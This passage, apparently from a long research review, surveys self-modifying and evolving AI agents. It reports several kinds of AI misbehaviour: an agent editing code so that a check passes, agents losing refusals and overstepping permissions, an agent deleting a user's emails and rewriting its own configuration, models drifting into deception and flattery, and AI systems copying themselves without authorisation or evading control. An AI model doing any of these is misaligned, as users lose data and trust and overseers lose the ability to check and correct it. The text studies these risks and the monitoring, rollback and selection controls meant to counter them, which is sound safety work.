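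A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a more structured record, so the agent may not have intended to cheat, though its score would have been the same if it had. Hiding the checking code did not prevent the problem, although the researchers saw more gaming when they left it visible. The check was vulnerable because it depended on markers produced by code the agent could edit.

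### Agents that edit how they improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for proposing features is fixed and designed for coding. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the part that solves tasks and the part that makes changes into one program and let the agent edit both. On Polyglot, the new system's gains were similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The new system also learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, with a test score of 0.71, and to write reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot.

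Zhang and colleagues then moved agents from these two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They fixed the agents' improvement procedures and ran 50 rounds. The score rose from 0 to 0.63 with a transferred agent, while the original agent typically made no progress. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave a score of 0.62. The evolved procedures kept a record of which changes had worked and stored notes for later rounds.

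The jump from zero overstates the improvement, because the first agents failed mostly because they didn't give their answers in the required format. When both kinds of agent could keep changing their procedures for 200 rounds, the transferred agents reached 0.64 and those that started afresh reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. The transferred procedures gave the agents a faster start, but it is unclear whether they led to better agents in the end.

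When agents can edit the procedure they use to improve themselves, a fault in one agent's procedure can affect every change its descendants make. Partly for safety, Zhang and colleagues did not let agents change how the system chose parents or scored results in the main experiments. They regard this as a limitation, however, and report early experiments in which agents could change how parents were chosen.

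### Misevolution experiments

The Darwin Gödel Machine was tested for coding skill, which cannot show whether its agents became more willing to do harm. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety directly in other systems. They call self-modification that leads to unintended harm "misevolution", and they studied how it arises from changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

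To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models made up themselves. Some, with 7 and 14 billion weights, had trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. Another was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that had trained on planning tasks it had helped to generate. All of them became less safe. When the researchers repeated the Absolute Zero training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps, although the training problems contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

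The memory experiment used Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model. The agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and gave it requests for malicious code. In the workflow experiment, they used a program called AFlow to improve how a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model approached coding tasks, then tested the result on the same requests.

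| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers and then combined them or picked the best. This tended to favour a detailed answer over a cautious one. A rough calculation suggests how much this can lower the refusal rate. If the model refuses a request 36.3% of the time, the three attempts are independent and any answer beats a refusal, then the whole system refuses only when all three attempts do, which is 0.363³ or about 4.8% of the time. Shao and colleagues measured 5.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine also adopted the method of making several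 attempts and choosing the best, because it improves coding scores.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory about what people want. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. For example, a customer-service agent whose refunds had earned high ratings might offer one to a customer who had only asked a question. Seven leading models made no unsafe choices without these histories, but with them made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases on average. The researchers wrote the histories to invite such mistakes, so the figure does not measure how often the mistakes happen in ordinary use.

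They also let one customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. The agent's safety remained stable for a long time, then dropped sharply at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. This was a single scenario with only ten test questions per check, but it suggests that safety may drop too suddenly for anyone to notice a trend.

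To test tool reuse, the researchers gave agents two related tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking archive files in the first task, then use it in the second on a file that could overwrite something important. Across eight models and 25 kinds of vulnerability, agents carried out the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. In about half of those cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Agents might make the same mistakes with a new tool, so this figure does not measure how much of the danger comes from reuse.

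Agents were also poor at rejecting dangerous tools from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

The mitigations helped but did not solve the problem. Telling the agent that its memories were only for reference produced the improvement in the table and cut unsafe choices in the 40 cases to 51.4%. A safety instruction at the step that combines the answers had a smaller effect on the workflow. Extra safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The largest gain came from telling models to check outside projects for danger before using them, which raised the most cautious model's refusal rate to 69%.

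These experiments are strong evidence that improving an agent's skills can weaken its safeguards, even when nobody attacks it. They provide less evidence about long-term evolution, since most follow one agent through a few updates instead of a population through many generations.

### What a certificate can cover

Gong and colleagues explain that an unsafe change lasts if the selection rule favours it, the system stores it and later versions inherit it. Suppose two coding agents get round a missing permission to finish a task. One keeps no record of the workaround, so the failure ends there. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses it again, and a later model trains on the resulting work.

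Sheth and colleagues use this dependence on time to argue against certifying an open-ended system once and then deploying it. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact number T, which could be a program, a discovery or a new version of an agent. The observer accepts an artifact if its expected harm is no more than a limit ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < T such that

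R(t, t′) ≤ ε and R(t, T) > ε.

A system can produce an acceptably safe artifact today and a later one that is too dangerous to accept. They give a similar condition for alignment with human values.

The condition describes a way certification can fail but does not prove that any particular system will fail. The definition of open-endedness that Sheth and colleagues adopt requires later artifacts to be harder to predict, but an unpredictable artifact can be harmless, like an unfamiliar tune. They acknowledge that the alignment condition does not follow from novelty and learnability alone. Read literally, the formula also applies only if the observer can already estimate the danger of the later artifact. It is more worrying if nobody can estimate that danger reliably until the artifact exists.

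Sheth and colleagues cite other people's accounts of two incidents with OpenClaw that illustrate the difficulty. In one, an agent was supposed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the contents and lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the effect on its behaviour for two weeks.

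Even a small risk per change adds up. Suppose each accepted change has a 2% chance of removing a safeguard without anyone noticing, the chances are independent and nobody repairs the damage. The chance of losing the safeguard within 50 changes is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep it below 5%, the risk per change would have to be at most about 0.1%. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in two weeks, but they formed a branching tree, so no single agent had inherited 80 changes.

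The independence assumption may be too optimistic. If losing the safeguard raises the score, as it might when refusals count as failed tasks, selection will favour changes that remove it. The calculation also leaves out repair, which most proposals for keeping self-modifying agents safe try to add.

### Retesting, protection and rollback

The simplest proposal is to repeat the safety tests after every change. If a test catches nine out of ten losses and the designers reject those changes, the risk per change falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the risk over 50 changes falls from 64% to about 10%. The test must be large enough to catch partial damage. If a damaged safeguard fails on 5% of harmful requests, a test of ten requests will miss the damage about 60% of the time, while a test of a hundred will miss it less than 1% of the time.

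Some agents change while they work, so there is no obvious time to test them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. A fixed test can also become outdated as an agent gains abilities its designers had not considered. Sheth and colleagues therefore want safety tests that change along with the system, and people or programs that look for new failures. This approach is more likely to reveal unfamiliar dangers, but it makes results from different generations harder to compare.

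Designers can also put some components beyond the agent's reach. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the Darwin Gödel Machine an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and stop the rest. Agent 114 shows that such protection has to cover everything the evaluation depends on, including the records it uses. Even that may not be enough. In the workflow experiment, the system refused harmful requests far less often because the code around the language model had changed, even though the model and its training to refuse them stayed the same.

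If a bad change gets through, the designers can return to an earlier version. Shao and colleagues recommend a permanent log of all changes, saved versions that have passed safety tests, and a tested way to restore them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already holds its earlier agents. But rollback works only after somebody notices the problem, and it cannot bring back deleted emails or undo a data leak. Gong and colleagues add that a fault's effects may remain in later skills, or in models trained on the agent's work, even after the fault is removed, so designers also need to know which systems inherited those effects.

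The remaining proposal is to select for safety as well as skill. Gong and colleagues suggest using security checks when choosing which changes to keep, so that an agent that ignores permissions cannot win through a higher task score. This resembles viability evolution, which removes any candidate outside set limits, however good it is in other respects. Selecting for safety could stop the slow loss of safeguards that coding scores do not measure, and the tame foxes show that selection can act on such a trait quickly.

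It also makes the safety measure a target for selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on honest tool use was a small trial of this approach, and it produced an agent that invented fewer results. But selecting on the score alone would have favoured agent 114, whose flaw the researchers discovered by looking at its code.

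## Selection that no one designed

Selecting agents for safety requires someone to control which agents get copied, but outside experiments often nobody does. For example, a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people download them, and some fine-tune the model for their own purposes and publish the result. Versions that users like attract more downloads and modifications, so people's separate choices determine which versions spread, without anyone deciding what the process as a whole should favour.

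### Conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin worked out what a population needs for natural selection to occur in it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, states his conditions as follows:

1. **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
2. **Retention:** later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

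The conditions do not require genes or even reproduction. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which changed from version to version and copied each other's successful features, while unpopular ones such as Internet Explorer died out.

AI systems already vary, since developers build many models and users adapt them with different data, prompts and tools. They also resemble their predecessors. A fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original learned, and even a model trained from scratch usually reuses an earlier design and much of the same data. Some models also spread far more widely than others. AI systems therefore meet all three conditions for selection, with people doing nearly all the copying. Soup recipes meet them too, because cooks alter them and pass them on. Meeting the conditions guarantees that some traits will spread, but it doesn't show which ones.

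Hendrycks also points to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

Here z is how much of the trait a system has, w is the number of copies it leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz is the average change in z from a system to its copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes made during copying, for example by a developer who trains each new version to have less of the trait.

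Suppose 1% of systems have some trait, and people copy these systems 10% more often than the rest. The ratio of systems with the trait to those without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 per round. After 50 rounds it is about 117 to 99, so 54% of systems have the trait, and after 100 rounds more than 99% do. Now suppose somebody also removes a tenth of the copies with the trait each round. The factor becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the share of systems with the trait falls from 1% to about 0.6% after 50 rounds.

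A modest control can therefore stop a trait with a modest advantage, provided it catches every form of the trait equally well. If one carrier in a hundred passes on a way to avoid removal, these systems start at 0.01% of the population and keep the full 10% advantage. They make up more than half the population after 97 rounds, compared with 49 rounds for the trait if there were no control. People who disagree about AI evolution mostly disagree about who controls the copying and how completely.

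### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that the traits that spread will tend to be selfish. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the behaviour spreads even though no lion is trying to spread it.

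His argument has two premises, that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He supports the first with a story about companies that compete by handing more work to AI agents. At first people check the agents' output carefully. After months without a mistake they check less, because checking costs money, and they start giving the agents bank accounts, the power to hire people and vaguer goals. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. Eventually the agents help to build their successors, and the original designers' intentions matter less with each generation.

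To support the second premise, he compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must never get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes that are profitable and hard to detect, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. Agents that only appear useful may spread too, since buyers often cannot tell them from useful ones.

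The comparison depends on what the extra options cost. If a company pays heavy fines for its agent's crimes, or if customers will not buy an agent they cannot trust, the law-abiding agent may be the one that spreads. Hendrycks presents his stories as hypothetical, and he recommends regulation and institutions that reward cooperation, which would change these costs. The argument gives good reason to expect pressure towards selfish behaviour where supervision is weak and bad conduct pays, but it does not show how much of the AI market meets those conditions.

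### What audiences reward

Batu El and James Zou tested a related claim in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) by simulating three contests in which language models competed for people's approval. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts. Other language models played the audience and chose between the messages, and El and Zou used these choices to train the models that wrote them.

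| Contest | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

These changes appeared even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Although nobody rewarded deception as such, it spread because the audience preferred messages that contained it, or preferred something that came with it, such as a more confident tone.

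The percentages are relative to the models' earlier behaviour, so the near tripling of disinformation on social media does not by itself show whether it was common or rare. The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not complain, ask for a refund or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou also deliberately trained the models on the audience's choices. Their experiment is evidence about what an audience's approval can reward, but much weaker evidence about what happens in a market where developers also watch for dishonesty.

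In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. Users had rated individual answers, and probably few of them wanted a model that flattered them. OpenAI could correct the mistake quickly because it ran every copy of the model itself. It could not have recalled the weights if it had published them.

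Selection by audiences may also reduce variety. *The sterile society* (2026) describes recommendation algorithms and language models as systems that keep updating their measure of success from what users click on and share. Popular outputs then become the material for the next round, so people see more and more of the same. The paper supports this with argument rather than experiment, but the claim fits what happened when a vision-language model replaced Picbreeder's users and kept returning to the same few images.

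### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a broader warning in PNAS in April 2026. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two ways this can happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction, as farmers do with cattle. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and whatever copies itself successfully becomes more common. The researchers expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the second scenario because these appear even in very simple systems, including Tierra, where programs evolved to use their neighbours' copying code.

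They do not consider breeding safe either. Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits such as milk yield or fruit size, which do not help them escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help them escape. A caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, makes this contrast and warns that such selection may erode control.

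An AI system would not have to be more intelligent than people to harm them. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. Harm does not require hostility either. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports another of the paper's examples, the cyanobacteria that filled the Earth's atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. An AI system that copied itself efficiently could similarly harm people by using up computing power and electricity they need.

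These examples show that intelligence and malice are unnecessary, but they do not show that an AI system is about to behave like a virus. Rabies evolved over an immense number of generations that spread without help, while AI systems still depend on people for hardware and power. The PNAS paper treats self-maintenance and open-ended evolution as thresholds that AI has not crossed, and describes self-improving systems as remaining mostly in closed test environments. However, researchers have reported tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to or without authorisation.

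### Why AI could evolve faster than organisms

Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but 50 generations of software take about seven weeks if developers or agents produce a new version every day. Hendrycks expects generations to become even shorter once agents can edit their own code.

AI systems can also inherit in ways that most organisms cannot. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, in its weights or in stored notes, whereas a blacksmith's children are not born with his muscles. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Developers can also merge two models, or move an adapter, a small set of additional weights, from one model to another. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria that pick up a resistance gene from another species. A language model can also propose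 changes that are likely to help, as in the program-search systems, instead of relying on random mutation.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare these forms of inheritance in a mathematical model. Every individual in a lineage chooses action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation the environment rewards a with probability p and b otherwise, and individuals that chose the unrewarded action leave no offspring. A lineage that always chooses a will die out the first time the environment rewards b. Growth is fastest in the long run if f equals p, and a lineage with any other f loses

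R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

of logarithmic growth per generation.

Suppose the environment changes so that p is 0.7, while nearly everyone still has f = 0.5. R is then 0.082, so their lineage grows about 8% less per generation than one with f = 0.7. Under Darwinian inheritance f never changes within a lineage, so the population can adapt only if the better lineage displaces the other. This typically takes about 56 generations if the better lineage starts at 1% of the population, and 168 if it starts at one in a million. If no such lineage exists, the population cannot adapt without new mutations.

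Lamarckian inheritance removes this dependence on rare individuals. If learning closes half the gap between f and p in every generation and offspring inherit the result, f reaches 0.675 after three generations and R falls below 0.002. In the third version, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best. They prove that if learning is effective enough, this version is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Generating more variants always helps, but on hard problems the benefit approaches a limit.

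The speed is harmful if the agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, because generating more variants makes them settle on the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their measured performance improves. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on actual offspring instead of the agents' measurements, though the correction may be slow. Lo and Zhao count growth as success, so natural selection is a remedy in their model, while Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a danger. Selection restores whatever grows fastest, which is good for people only if growth depends on serving them.

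### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less reason there is to expect the traits that blind competition produces. Companies, customers and regulators want AI systems that are helpful and obedient, so developers select for docility, as people did when breeding dogs. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems if buyers prefer obedient ones.

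In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry extends this reply to the PNAS paper. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cited the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which of its agents reproduce. He also doubts that selecting for ability weakens control, since chess programs far surpass the best human players after decades of selection for strength and are no harder to switch off. But a chess program can only choose moves, so greater strength gives it no new way to resist anyone, whereas an agent that writes code and uses online accounts has more ways to cause trouble as it becomes more capable.

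The hardest case for both sides is an open network with many selectors. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, criminals for skill at hacking, and competitors for speed of release. Boudry replies that domestication never had central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices, often without thinking about breeding, and produced many kinds of crops and dogs. Different preferences may also prevent any single type of AI from taking over. If a criminal breeds a system for hacking, its harmful traits come from the criminal's intentions, not from blind evolution.

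This reply makes it clear who would be responsible, but it is less reassuring about the results. Boudry himself compares AI systems bred for engagement to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive and which have killed many millions of people without any blind selection. The argument from different preferences also works only for traits on which the selectors differ, as dog owners did on size and coat. If users, advertisers and platforms all favour whatever holds attention, their separate choices select for the same trait, as the flattery in GPT-4o suggests. The label "domestication" fits cases in which many people select without noticing what they are selecting for, but much of what Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear also fits that description.

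A better test is whether anyone can stop a variant from spreading after finding a fault in it. A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it. Nobody can recall published weights, but a person still has to decide to run each copy. Neither limit would apply to a system that obtained its own computing power and copied itself there. Boudry calls such systems feral, like domestic animals that have begun to breed in the wild.

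### Where the two sides agree

Boudry and Friederich concede that superintelligent AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies, in an abstract reproduced in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, by accident or because somebody releases them, and he would probably ban self-replicating agents. He agrees that they would be hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt would leave the most evasive ones to reproduce, like the evasive 0.01% in the earlier example.

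Both sides also think that human-level intelligence is the wrong milestone to watch for, and that developers still control most of the selection in current systems. They disagree about how quickly this could change and how bad the consequences would be.

Boudry expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses. Virus writers and defenders have competed for decades, and neither side has won permanently. Parasites seldom exterminate their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could help to hunt the feral ones. These considerations make extinction less likely, but most computer viruses change because people rewrite them, so their history is weak evidence about programs that could improve their own methods of evasion. An arms race can also do great harm without ending in extinction. Smallpox, for example, killed hundreds of millions of people but never came close to wiping out humanity.

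### Precaution and the limits of testing

In *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), a letter to PNAS, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but said that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated in their paper how close it is. In their July response, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three argue that breeding can fail even while people control it, because breeders can test only the phenotype. For an AI system, that means its behaviour in the situations they try. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a model given 100,000 tasks a day will then cause about ten disasters a day. Rare failures are a problem for any complicated product, but testers have less time to find them in one that keeps changing.

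They also argue that it does not matter whether deception comes from evolution or, as Boudry suggests, from human writing in the training data. Either way, a deceptive agent might influence people in order to gain more abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variation. Boudry answers that developers train against deception whenever they notice it, so deceptive systems leave fewer descendants. That is true of the deception they notice, but Ofria's digital organisms faced similar selection, and some of them evolved to behave well only during the test.

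Their main reply is an appeal to precaution. They cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration by saying that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Because the declaration requires measures to be cost-effective, Boudry can still ask how likely that outcome is. The declaration's weaker principle still supports action now, since some controls cost little and nobody can call back a system once it has spread by itself.

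### From a warning to a threshold

The controls proposed in the PNAS paper target copying, inheritance and selection. The Brighter Side of News lists human approval before a system deploys or hosts itself, records of where adapters and merged models came from, routine tests that penalise deception, licences, staged releases and audits. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that human control over reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete.

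In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) made a similar proposal for robots that evolve in the real world, where 3D printers and robot arms build each new generation. They worried that such robots might multiply until they used up local resources, acquire harmful habits that help with their task (such as cutting up car tyres for the rubber), or come to dominate people. They suggested that robots should be able to reproduce only in a few central facilities, which could count them, test each new one and shut down the process with a kill switch. Because robots might evolve ways round these controls, the researchers also suggested making reproduction depend on an ingredient that people supply.

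A central factory is conceivable for robots because they need parts, but software needs only a computer. Many people already have copies of published models, so no one can fully control the copying of those models any longer. Computing power is the closest equivalent to Eiben and colleagues' ingredient, since a copy does nothing until somebody provides a machine to run it.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators cannot apply any of these controls until they can tell which systems are evolvable. They propose checking for five properties:

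- The system can create new copies or instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting itself, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as rewards, popularity, sales or success at evading controls.
- It can act on its surroundings through a browser, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

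A customer-service agent might keep notes on past conversations and rewrite its own instructions, while its owner keeps the versions that customers rate highly and lets them use a browser. This agent has all five properties except the first. If the owner also lets it rent cloud computers and start new copies there, it has all five, although the model inside it is no more capable than before. An assessment of the model alone would not detect the change.

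Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to record the descent of prompts, memories, tools and adapters, so that an investigator could trace a fault to the versions that inherited it. Before release, developers would have to show that an agent cannot obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each variant would have to run in an isolated environment, pass shutdown tests specified beforehand and carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke.

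Most of these are prohibitions, and the proposal gives no numbers, such as how long a memory must last to count as inherited or how strong selection must be before the controls apply. Signatures and records help only if whoever runs a copy checks them, which a criminal would not do. The rule against obtaining cloud computers may be easier to enforce, because the companies that rent them out can refuse a customer that turns out to be a program.
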